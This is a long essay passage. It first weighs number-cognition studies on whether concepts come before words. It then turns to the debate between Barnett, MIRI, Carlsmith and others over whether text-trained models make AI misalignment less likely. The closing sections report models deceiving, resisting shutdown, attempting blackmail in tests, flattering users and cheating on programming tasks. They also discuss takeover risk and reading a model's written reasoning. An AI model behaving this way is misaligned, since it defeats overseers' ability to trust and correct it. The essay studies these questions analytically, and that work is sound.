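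In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, the linguist Jeffrey Watumull rejects the conclusion of Fedorenko and colleagues' 2024 paper altogether. He argues that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. His case rests on aesthetic philosophy and a theory of grammar, so it is hard to weigh against evidence from patients who can reason without grammar. The evidence about number is a more serious problem for the reply, and Fedorenko and both her coauthors helped produce it.

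### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, tested seven of them on matching tasks. In the simplest, he laid out a row of batteries and asked the participant to lay out a matching row. They were usually right with two or three, but only around 75% of the time with larger numbers. When he turned his row at a right angle to theirs, or let them see it for only a second, they did much worse.

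On average, the participants put out almost exactly the right number, and the spread of their answers was about 0.15 times the size of the set. For eight batteries, the spread would be about 1.2, so they would often put out seven or nine. College students show about the same spread when they estimate without counting. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could not represent exact quantities as small as four or five, and that this was a rare case in which a language determines what its speakers can think.

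Researchers at MIT, in *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, worried that his participants had misunderstood what he wanted. They note that in one of his videos a speaker tells a participant that "he wants you to do it faster". Members of the group therefore repeated the tests with the linguist Daniel Everett, who speaks Pirahã. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first checked the vocabulary. They asked people how many spools of thread there were as they added spools one at a time, and again as they took them away from a set of ten. When the number was rising, people always described a single spool with the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one". When it was falling, they used the same word for as many as six spools, so it probably means something like "few".

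The researchers then asked fourteen adults to match spools with rubber balloons. Almost everyone succeeded when the two rows were side by side, but accuracy fell by more than half when participants had to keep track of the number across space or time. Frank and colleagues took the side-by-side result as evidence that the Pirahã have the idea of an exact quantity. They suspected that the batteries in Gordon's study had rolled around on an uneven surface.

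Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later repeated the test with the same materials but fourteen different people. Everett (2013) compares the results in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*. The table shows how many trials ended in an exact match.

| Task | Frank and colleagues | Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| Visible row, balloons placed alongside | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Visible row at a right angle | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
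| Row hidden after viewing | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 | not part of the comparison |

The studies' results differ only on the simplest task. Everett thought it highly improbable that confusion explained the failures, because confused people would not produce such a regular pattern of errors, and he looked for differences between the villages instead. The dispute bears on whether people can grasp exact equality without number words. Either way, the Pirahã could not reliably remember and reproduce an exact number above three.

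Pirahã life differs from city life in many ways besides vocabulary, and people who rarely need exact numbers may have little reason to master them. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, addressed this by studying four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures, known as homesigns. But these adults had jobs, handled money and lived among people who counted.

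All four could identify coins and notes and tell which were worth more. But they had trouble matching numbers above three. The researchers showed them objects or knocked on their fists, and asked them to produce the same number. They were right on 93% of trials up to three and only 33% above three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91% on the larger numbers, and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor a lack of schooling explains the difference.

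The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. In one test, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many, and then either changed the number or did something irrelevant, such as stirring them. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it, and they nearly always adjusted their fingers in the right direction. But they lacked a dependable way to reach the new number.

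The best evidence that words themselves make the difference comes from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, because some Tsimane' adults can count much further than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, gave 30 of them a matching task and estimated where each person switched from exact to approximate answers. Nobody was exact beyond the highest number they could count to aloud. This is a correlation, and people who deal with large numbers more often might learn both more number words and better ways of keeping track. But the limit varied with each person's vocabulary within a single culture, which is hard to explain if the words are only labels.

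Other results are less decisive. da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, studied twelve speakers of Awetý, which has twenty number words. The speakers handled exact numbers up to 20 about as well as Portuguese speakers did, but the tests stopped at 20, so they couldn't show how people handle numbers that Awetý has no words for. The paper also cites work on Indigenous Australian children suggesting that exact number can develop through abilities not specific to language.

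### Where people stop on the way to "five"

LOGI's proposed lessons go from persistent objects to one-to-one pairing to "five", without using words at any stage. Studies of number show how far people and animals get on a similar path.

The early steps don't seem to require language. In *One-to-one correspondence without language*, Koopman, Arre and colleagues (2019) let three baboons choose between two containers of food holding, for example, four and five pieces. When the experimenters filled one container and then the other, the baboons chose the larger amount 56.3% of the time, barely better than chance. When the experimenters dropped one piece into each container at the same time and then added an extra piece to one, the figure rose to 66.9%. The baboons apparently made some use of the one-to-one match between the pieces before the extra one was added.

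The homesigners got further but stopped close to LOGI's fourth step, where pairing becomes a general test for "the same number as". They sometimes raised one finger for each visible object, then used the fingers to decide how many objects to put out. But they did not use this method when the objects came one after another, which is when it would have been most useful. They also did not simply place their own objects beside the experimenter's. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the homesigners may not have realised that pairing guarantees equal numbers.

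Most children who grow up with number words also take a different route from LOGI's. Koopman and colleagues note that two-year-olds can learn to recite the numbers, but don't understand that each word refers to an exact quantity until they are about three and a half. For more than a year, "six" may be little more to them than the word between "five" and "seven". A language model early in training is in a similar position, because it has the order of the tokens but hasn't yet learned how to use it.

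LOGI's path may still be possible. The AI in Yudkowsky's example stores a group of five things and compares new groups with it, so the stored group partly replaces a number word. Edward Gibson, who co-wrote the Tsimane' study, told Medical Xpress (2022) that people need some explicit way to represent even five or six exactly, but that fingers could serve instead of words. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives an abacus as another example. So an AI with a reliable memory might well learn the concept "five" without language. But the evidence counts against LOGI's description of words as tags that people attach to concepts they already have, because for numbers above four the symbol seems to help make the concept usable.

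Exact number may not be the only such case. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that deaf adult homesigners, who had active social lives but no shared language, had not learned from watching other people that someone can believe something untrue. However, growing up without language may cause problems beyond a missing vocabulary, which is a reason for caution about all the studies of deaf people who lacked early language. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) found effects even on the small numbers that supposedly need no words.

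Whether people learn the concept or the word first therefore depends on the concept. Infants have rough ideas of objects and number before any words, children can learn the word "six" well before they know what six is, and most adults learn about inflation from other people. A defender of the concept-before-language view could answer that whoever invented the first number words must have had the concept already, because there was nobody to learn it from. But an inventor might have started by making marks or folding down fingers, and worked out the concept by using them. LOGI allows for something similar when it describes human thought and language as evolving together. Nobody has evidence of how the first counting system arose, so the claim that the first people to put a concept into words always had the concept already remains a guess.

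### What a concept's origin does and doesn't tell us

Even if the guess is right, and people formed every concept in the training text before they had a word for it, it doesn't follow that a model lacks those concepts, or that it acquired them in the order LOGI requires. A student who learns about quarks from a textbook has borrowed the concept from physicists, but if she can use it to solve new problems, we would say she has it. People born blind also learn much of what they know about colour from others, and can reason with that knowledge.

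A defender of the concept-before-language view can point out that the student already had thousands of concepts from her own experience, while the model started with none. This difference concerns whether the model's concepts are grounded in experience, not whether they were borrowed, because it would exist even if the training text had no human authors.

Othello-GPT comes close to being a model that learned a concept without borrowing it from people. It learned to represent the board from randomly generated games. People invented Othello, but the games didn't record anyone's thoughts about the positions, so the network borrowed at most the rules.

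The idea that a model receives "finished" concepts also conflicts with LOGI, in which a sentence carries only tags and the listener has to supply the concepts. A model that starts with no concepts and ends with some has therefore done something LOGI rules out. The writers provided evidence of their concepts in the text, but the model had to reconstruct those concepts using only prediction error as feedback.

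The reply does establish that not all minds could have begun by learning from text, because somebody had to write the text. But a later mind could still learn words first.

### Can a predictor know more than the people it predicts?

If text contained only what its authors understood, a model trained on it might only be able to repeat them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training task doesn't impose this limit. He asks readers to imagine being shut in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and asks whether this would ever require more intelligence than that of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

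His first example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write an entry, someone picks two primes, such as 53 and 61, multiplies them, and writes "3233, 53, 61". A reader who has seen only "3233" must factor it to predict what comes next, which is harder than multiplying. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer can still produce an entry in a moment, but no known method would let the reader factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

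Yudkowsky argues that a predictor may have to be more capable than the writer, because the writer can choose what to say or look it up, while the predictor has to anticipate it. He does not expect language models to factor such numbers. The results section of a scientific paper is a less artificial example. The researchers ran the experiment and copied down the result, so they didn't need to foresee it. To assign a high probability to the right number before reading it, a model would need information about the subject that the researchers had to find out.

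He concludes that the task is harder than "being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models that learned to do it ended up thinking as humans do. Predicting all of the internet's text is certainly beyond any person, but being a person also involves tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as foreseeing what other people will do. Training on a difficult task also doesn't guarantee any particular level of ability, since a model can reduce its error by learning to copy common phrases and still be hopeless at factoring numbers.

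The argument removes a reason to think that a model can't surpass its sources, but it isn't evidence that any model has. It also weakens the claim that a model's concepts are borrowed. A paper's results section depends on the world as well as on the researchers' concepts, so a model that learns to predict that text may find regularities that none of the researchers had noticed.

In the 2023 post, Yudkowsky treats text as evidence from which a powerful enough learner could work out a great deal about whatever produced it. This is a considerable change from his view in 2002, though he doesn't mention LOGI in the post or withdraw its claims about the senses.

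### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation for intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, while an intelligent system needs to learn what will happen. He argued that a language model in training has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can show it that it chose badly. He also said that children learn mainly by trying things and observing the consequences, as squirrels do, rather than by imitation, and that language is a thin layer on top of that.

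Patel suggested that imitation might at least give a system a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed. He thought that a starting point has to be a belief about something the system can later check, and that a model that only produces what people would say has no such beliefs.

Yudkowsky's example of the results section is a partial answer, since text does test a model's predictions against events, though only through somebody's account of them. Sutton is right that the model can't investigate a question of its own this way. It can learn from the experiments in the text, but if two theories fit all of them equally well, it can't run a new experiment to decide between them.

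The same year, Sutton and David Silver, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They point out that a system that had learned to reason from what people wrote 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by appealing to spirits. A system that learns only from human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning and needs contact with the world to correct them. The text also doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet.

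The reply about borrowed concepts and Sutton's objection both put experience first. But the reply is about where a model's concepts came from, and Sutton is mostly concerned with whether the model can improve on them. Improvement is easier to test, since we can look for things the model discovered that nobody had told it.

### Mathematics as a test of originality

Mathematics suits this test because a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it, and a model can work on one without eyes or hands. People can still easily mistake a borrowed result for an original one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, had listed these as open only because he didn't know of any solutions. He replied that the model had found solutions that were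 already published.

High exam scores don't show whether a model's concepts are borrowed, either. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The problem setters already had answers, so the score shows that the model can do extremely difficult mathematics, but not that it found anything new.

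The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* are a better test. OpenAI has not publicly released the model that produced them. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had very little time to examine them.

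A Lean proof gives strong assurance that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and that nobody had proved the theorem before. If even a modest share of the manuscripts pass both checks, the model has gone beyond its sources in the sense that matters most to Sutton, because it has proved theorems that no person had written down.

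New theorems don't necessarily involve new concepts, however. A model could prove an open conjecture using only ideas that mathematicians had already defined. The reply that a model's concepts are borrowed would be weaker if a model introduced a definition that mathematicians then found useful, as they did with the idea of a group in the nineteenth century. It will take years to see whether any definition in these manuscripts becomes useful in this way.

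### How much of the credit belongs to text?

Developers train the best mathematical models both on text and through reinforcement learning, which gives the models extensive practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by attempting proofs and having a program check them.

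In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to give practice to a model that had learned only to predict text. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition, with a single attempt at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By this measure, most of its ability came from practice.

Judged by many attempts, text deserves more of the credit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models up to hundreds of tries at each problem. Models with extra practice did better when they had only a few tries, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems in the end. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

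1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92

Practice can make that rare success dependable without giving the model any idea it couldn't already produce. With enough tries, a model may also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, which would make the original models look better than they are. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models, trained for much longer, may have moved further from their starting points.

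There is no single figure for how much of a discovery comes from text, but the roles of text and practice are clearer. As with agents that learn to repair programs, the model gets plausible first attempts from text and learns through practice which ones work. This confirms Sutton's view that imitation is not enough, but counts against his claim that imitation doesn't provide a useful start. It also poses a problem for LOGI, because the experience that corrects the model's concepts comes after the words, and in mathematics that experience consists entirely of symbols.

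### What the reply saves and what it costs

The reply that a model's concepts are borrowed from people depends on claim 1, that human concepts come before words, but doesn't support it. Claim 1 is well supported for objects and approximate number but doubtful for exact numbers above four, so the reply works best for the concepts that infants have.

The argument that a model's concepts are borrowed can support only a weaker version of claim 2. The original claim is that any mind needs sensory experience to form concepts. Someone who says that a text-only model recovered its concepts from people has accepted that a mind without senses can have concepts, and can insist only that some other mind with senses was involved earlier. This weaker claim may well be true of every language model in use, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build once the text exists.

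A critic who says the model borrowed our concepts from text must give up claim 3 completely, because a model couldn't borrow concepts from text that doesn't carry enough to recover meaning. To keep claim 3, the critic must return to the argument that the model has no real concepts at all. Critics often make the two replies together, even though they contradict each other on whether text carries meaning.

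If the reply is right, it also undermines claim 4, that engineers must build the senses and concepts before language, because the writers' own senses and concepts did that job. It also doesn't support claim 5, that fluent language would arrive late, but it does explain well why that forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky was estimating how long a machine would take to develop concepts by itself, and the people who wrote the internet had already done much of the work.

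## Does learning concepts from text weaken the core arguments about AI risk?

People constantly write online about what they want, what they regret and what they think is wrong. A model that can recover their concepts of colour and place from this text should also recover something of their concepts of harm, fairness and a reasonable request. Since 2023, people who study AI risk have argued about whether this makes advanced AI less dangerous than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had claimed. They also disagree about what MIRI's members meant in texts written before models like GPT-4 existed.

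### Barnett's case for more optimism

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI used to treat getting human values into a machine as a main difficulty, and that part of this difficulty had turned out to be smaller than expected. His argument depends on distinguishing three achievements: an AI understanding what people value, people having a procedure they can consult that rates any outcome roughly as they would, and an AI being motivated to bring about the outcomes that rate highly.

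Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His claim was about what MIRI called the value identification or value specification problem. Understanding alone doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that knows what people value could lie about it or stay silent. When people ask GPT-4 whether an action is acceptable, it usually gives a reasonable answer. It also tends to do what users mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett thought that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

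Barnett cited several texts to show that MIRI had thought it would be hard to get an AI to learn human values. In 2016, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a talk the following year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a fairly realistic fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's decisions correctly to the result. Barnett thought GPT-4 was evidence that the first of these two problems was easier than MIRI had supposed.

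A year later, Barnett wrote that his wording had been careless, and he restated one of his main ideas. Around 2015, he said, many people who worried about AI expected its designers to give it a specific goal, which it would then pursue rigidly to an extreme. An AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible would sacrifice everything else to do so. Current models don't usually treat instructions this way. The restatement is easier to defend than the original because it concerns how the models behave and doesn't require turning a chatbot's opinions into a formal goal for another machine.

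### The mother in the burning building

Critics of MIRI often cite a story from 2007. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time unless it gets a specified result. If an outcome would normally happen with probability p, and the device resets time after it with probability r, the outcome's final probability is proportional to

p × (1 − r)

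If the user sets r at 0.99 for heads and 0.01 for tails before tossing a fair coin, the products are 0.005 for heads and 0.495 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in to fetch her. The pump doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 20 metres, and that outcome escapes a reset one time in a million. A gas explosion that would throw her 200 metres has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, but it escapes a reset one time in a hundred. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁷ for the firefighter and 10⁻⁶ for the explosion, so the explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue. These numbers are invented for illustration, but in the story the gas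 main does explode, and it hurls her body into the air.

If you forbid explosions, your mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and would need a rule for each. Yudkowsky compared this with teaching a machine arithmetic by storing every sum separately, a comparison he had already used to criticize hand-written knowledge. He concluded that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, and that the only safe genie is one that already judges outcomes as you do.

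The story is outdated as advice on how to instruct a machine. Someone who asks a language model to plan the rescue doesn't need to add that the mother should survive, because the model has learned from text what people usually want for their mothers. Human values are still just as complex, but the model's billions of parameters now represent that complexity, so the request doesn't have to spell it out.

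In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the story because people were citing it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said that this was false and that the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, not about an AI. That complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all our judgments. He wrote that it matters because it affects what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

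The note is right about the pump. The pump understands nothing, so its failure can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand us. But readers understandably took the story to be about AI, since it discusses more and less intelligent genies and ends by explaining what a safe one would need. Barnett replied that he didn't dispute the story's own conclusion, but objected to people using the story in a larger argument to show how hard it is to specify what we want.

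### Knowing without caring

MIRI's main answer to Barnett is that an AI can understand what we want without caring about it, a point summed up in the title of Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." The essay replies to the argument that an AI is too stupid to be a threat if it can't understand an instruction to be friendly, and that if it can, we only have to give the instruction.

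Bensinger pointed out that a superintelligent AI would understand our values accurately, but its intelligence wouldn't make it share them, so it might have no reason to comply. Barnett notes that the machine in Bensinger's essay does care about the goal its programmers wrote, and pursues it to the letter even though they had intended something else. That is a fair reading, and it fits the slogan because such a machine doesn't care what the programmers meant.

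Bensinger also explained why programmers couldn't just tell the AI to adopt our values once it was clever enough to understand them. They would have to put that instruction into the seed AI, which wouldn't yet understand it, and by the time it did, it would already be acting on whatever they had managed to write. Language models cast doubt on the premise that the seed AI couldn't understand the instruction, because they understand such instructions while still far from superintelligent. They don't cast doubt on the argument's other premise, that understanding the instruction later wouldn't change the AI's goals.

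In 2023, Yudkowsky said that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He considered it straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions, but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

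Soares had likewise written that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less in choosing the target. In another comment that Barnett quotes, he conceded that one possible reason to expect trouble doesn't apply to language models. The reason was that people would be completely foreign to an AI that grew from a mathematically simple seed with very little exposure to us. Soares didn't particularly remember anyone making this argument, but the AI that LOGI proposed fits the description well, since it would have started out among simulated billiard balls and might have learned to talk much later.

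The old texts don't entirely support MIRI's account of what it always believed. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of friendly AI was communication. Programmers would have to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully mark out. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge was never a serious part of the problem.

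In comments under the same essay, he said he expected an unfriendly AI to form a category of things people approve of, because it would need to predict our reactions. But that category would include successful bribes and lies. He understood morality as closer to what people would endorse if they knew the facts and had time to reflect, and an AI whose only goal was to influence us would have no reason to work that out.

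Language models don't fit this prediction neatly. They learned about human approval by predicting all sorts of writing, including moral philosophy, confessions and apologies, and representing what people think after they reflect would help them predict some of it. That doesn't show they represent it well enough. Barnett's standard was the judgment of an average person, and he defended it by pointing out that the 2007 story is about the judgments "you would make", not those of an ideal observer. He also quoted a later essay in which Yudkowsky says that by alignment he means only an AI that probably won't kill everyone, not a perfect match with human values.

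MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett cites in its 2017 version, is probably the best guide to what the institute believed before GPT-4. Its researchers wrote that programmers could hardly write out human intentions by hand, but that a machine might learn them from data, as it might learn to recognise cats. They added that it isn't enough for a system to work out what its makers intended. Humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. So MIRI did think specifying values was hard, as Barnett says, but it also treated motivation as a separate problem well before language models made that distinction useful to its case.

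### Is it enough to tell an AI to ask GPT-4?

One participant in the 2023 debate framed the disagreement as a question about how long a message must be to specify human values to an AI. If human values are complex, an AI that ends up with them has hit a very small target. But once GPT-4 exists, a short piece of code can tell another AI to ask GPT-4 what is good, so the target seems much larger. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his side.

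Another participant answered that it takes just as little code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up, and nobody thinks this solves the alignment problem. This drew the good reply that a stranger on the telephone is slow, lacks the context and may be much less intelligent than the AI. A language model could be part of the AI, draw on the same knowledge of the world and follow the AI's reasoning as it makes a decision.

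Yudkowsky raised a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can connect an AI to a value function in the abstract. The function has to take a physical form, such as a person who presses a button or a computer that prints a score. The AI may then come to care about the button or the score and treat the person's real wishes as irrelevant. Barnett thought people could keep control of the supervision, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and other software can help them check. This is a disagreement about engineering, and knowing how a model learned its concepts won't settle it.

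The complexity of human values may also matter less than either side assumed. A goal that takes N bits to write down is one of 2ᴺ strings of that length. If an AI's goal were drawn at random, a particular 100-bit goal would come up about once in 10³⁰ draws, so we wouldn't get the goal we wanted even if human values were that simple. In that case, most of the danger comes from not knowing how to choose an AI's goals, and complexity makes it only somewhat worse.

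A further reply concerns what happens as models get better. Let K(g | w) be the number of bits it takes to pick out a goal g for an AI that already has a model w of the world. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that among goals that fit the training equally well, each extra bit halves the probability:

P(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g | w))

If the goal we want takes 50 bits to specify and some unwanted goal takes 30, the unwanted goal is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. If a much better model of the world then cuts these to 30 bits and 10, both goals are easier to specify, but the unwanted one is still about a million times as likely.

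So learning from text has to make human values easier for an AI to represent relative to the alternatives, not just easier in absolute terms. It might, because people write far more about honesty and kindness than about most of the strange goals that worry MIRI. But nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, and the formula only applies if training favours simplicity in this particular way.

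One participant also asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts what a helpful answer would look like and doesn't in some sense want to give one. Its training began with prediction, but that doesn't show what sort of machinery the training produced. A sceptic replied that calling GPT-4 a predictor only describes the form of its output. Experiments that change a model's representation of a spider or a country show what the model uses to reach an answer, but not what it would pursue if it had more power.

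### What early understanding makes possible

The best reply to MIRI concerns the order in which abilities arrived. Barnett guessed that MIRI had considered it so hard to specify goals partly because it expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for that understanding to help. Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen such early language ability fits that guess. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post argued that people in 2007 knew a superintelligence could state human values in a usable form, but expected it to kill everyone first. By 2023, the reviewer added, they had a system that could do this approximately and hadn't killed anyone.

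If machines grasp human concepts long before they become more capable than people, developers have time that the early designs did not allow. They can tell a system what they want in ordinary words, read the reasoning it writes out, and use it to help with research on making its successors safe.

Bensinger doubted that machines' skill with language did much to solve the problem of AI risk. He was fairly sure that Yudkowsky, if told in 2008 that machines would be good with language years before superintelligence, would not have said that this solved a major part of the problem. He asked his critics to suppose that superintelligence was eight years away and to name concrete ways in which good language ability would help.

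One critic suggested making systems think in text that people can read, and argued that language is rich enough that a system forced to reason this way could compete with others and often beat them. The critic was sure that Bensinger could come up with more examples, and told him to think about it for a timed five minutes. Bensinger answered that MIRI had already shown interest in this idea by starting its Visible Thoughts Project. But he thought there was a big difference between a new line of research that might help a little and a solution to a major part of the problem.

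In experiments, Claude relied on its written steps for some of its mathematics but could also reason about a spider without writing the word. People who read a model's written reasoning therefore learn something about how it reached an answer, but they can't assume they are seeing all of it. LOGI's AI would have offered even less to read, since Yudkowsky expected it to think in structures of concepts without sentences. However, its builders would have had the advantage that they designed the machinery.

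Another participant, who mostly defended Yudkowsky, offered what may be the most useful way to frame the disagreement. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay was about what programmers can teach an AI "during its childhood". This participant wrote that the important question is whether people can still shape an AI's goals by the time it has a nearly complete understanding of what we mean by goodness. He accepted that the AIs of 2022 were surprisingly good at learning fuzzy human concepts while still incompetent at much else. But he doubted that AIs would understand goodness while their goals could still be shaped, because our values change when we reflect on them, and even a very intelligent person can't say where that reflection would lead.

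He also described a less ambitious plan, in which developers might teach an AI a narrower concept, such as helpfulness or caution, and use that AI to supervise a more capable one. He thought this plan probably looked better than it would have in 2008. The plan relies on concepts like caution, which models learned early, and it doesn't require anyone to settle the questions of moral philosophy first.

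In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops a similar position in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He argues that language models need to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, because their training begins with a vast amount of human writing. He accepts that a model can understand honesty without being honest, but he thinks that having the concept so early makes the concept more likely to shape what the model comes to want. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently.

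Carlsmith also sets a lower standard for a safe AI. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that we could let it run the future without being able to correct it, from a "corrigible" one, whose values are imperfect but which still doesn't take over. Carlsmith grants that current methods can't produce a safe sovereign. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to act outside human control, and that this leaves more room for error. Similarly, an image classifier can sort pictures differently from how people do, and make mistakes no person would make, but still be reliable enough to use.

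Carlsmith's optimism is limited because he thinks the motives of current models may well turn out to be strange, and that relying on such motives in machines more intelligent than we are is extremely dangerous. He wants people to use the safer, earlier systems to find a better approach. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

### The 2025 book and its critics

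Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after language models had become familiar, and they adapted their argument to these systems. A modern AI's goals come out of its training and aren't written by its developers. According to passages quoted by Barnett and colleagues, the book says that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to predict and almost certainly at odds with ours. Its main comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction but produced people who like ice cream.

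The book's other main claim is that there will be a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first attempt in the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss current models more directly in the book's online supplement. They consider friendly behaviour weak evidence of friendly motives, because developers trained the chatbots on human writing and then repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Many goals could lead a system to act nicely in ordinary conversation, and they think most of those goals would turn out badly if the system became much more capable. They also believe their theory of alien drives fits cases where models attempted blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users or encouraged delusions.

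Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When the evidence changed, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for it. An added claim that discounts friendly behaviour in advance does make the theory hard to test. Barnett and his colleagues compare discounting friendly behaviour to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade biscuits plans to poison the office.

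The charge that MIRI never revised its case is too strong, though. One defender described two layers of argument. The older one was about whether a carefully designed AI would keep its goals as it improved itself. The newer one, which became relevant with neural networks, is that training can produce goals nobody intended. On this account, the change made Yudkowsky more pessimistic, because developers now have less control over what they are building. So MIRI changed its reasons, and its conclusion became firmer. But it hasn't given much weight, at least in the passages its critics quote, to the possibility that human text might make a trained system's goals more human.

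Barnett and colleagues' best argument against the comparison with evolution is that natural selection could adjust only our genes, which contain nothing of what we learn during our lives, whereas training directly adjusts every parameter in a network. They liken training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where we can predict fairly well what the child will believe. This analogy is reasonable for familiar situations, but it is less useful for predicting what a system will do when it faces choices unlike any in its training, because two systems with different goals can behave identically until then.

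They also argue that every item on the supplement's list is recognisably human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was a person. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but it isn't reassuring, because the models learned about blackmail as well as honesty from text. A reader of their essay remarked that a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, if only out of selfishness. The case for danger requires only that a system we can't stop has goals that conflict with ours, whether or not those goals are alien.

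### How current models behave

Current models usually do what people mean. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use them every day, in situations absent from the training data, and that the models rarely do anything sinister. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI often treat each failure as evidence that alignment is hard without treating the many successes as evidence that it is easy. He adds that when models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for reasons a person could recognise, such as finishing a task.

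Some of that misbehaviour is serious. Carlsmith accepts that models are sometimes willing to deceive people or resist being shut down. According to the 2025 book's supplement, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.

A model this capable could probably understand that its users didn't want it to cheat, although it may have misjudged what counted as cheating in particular cases. If it understood and cheated anyway, its behavior is an example of the gap between knowing and caring that Bensinger described. A model can have excellent concepts and still not do what people want. The cheating doesn't show that the model had alien goals, or any lasting goals, since a system might cheat only because its training rewarded it for completing tasks.

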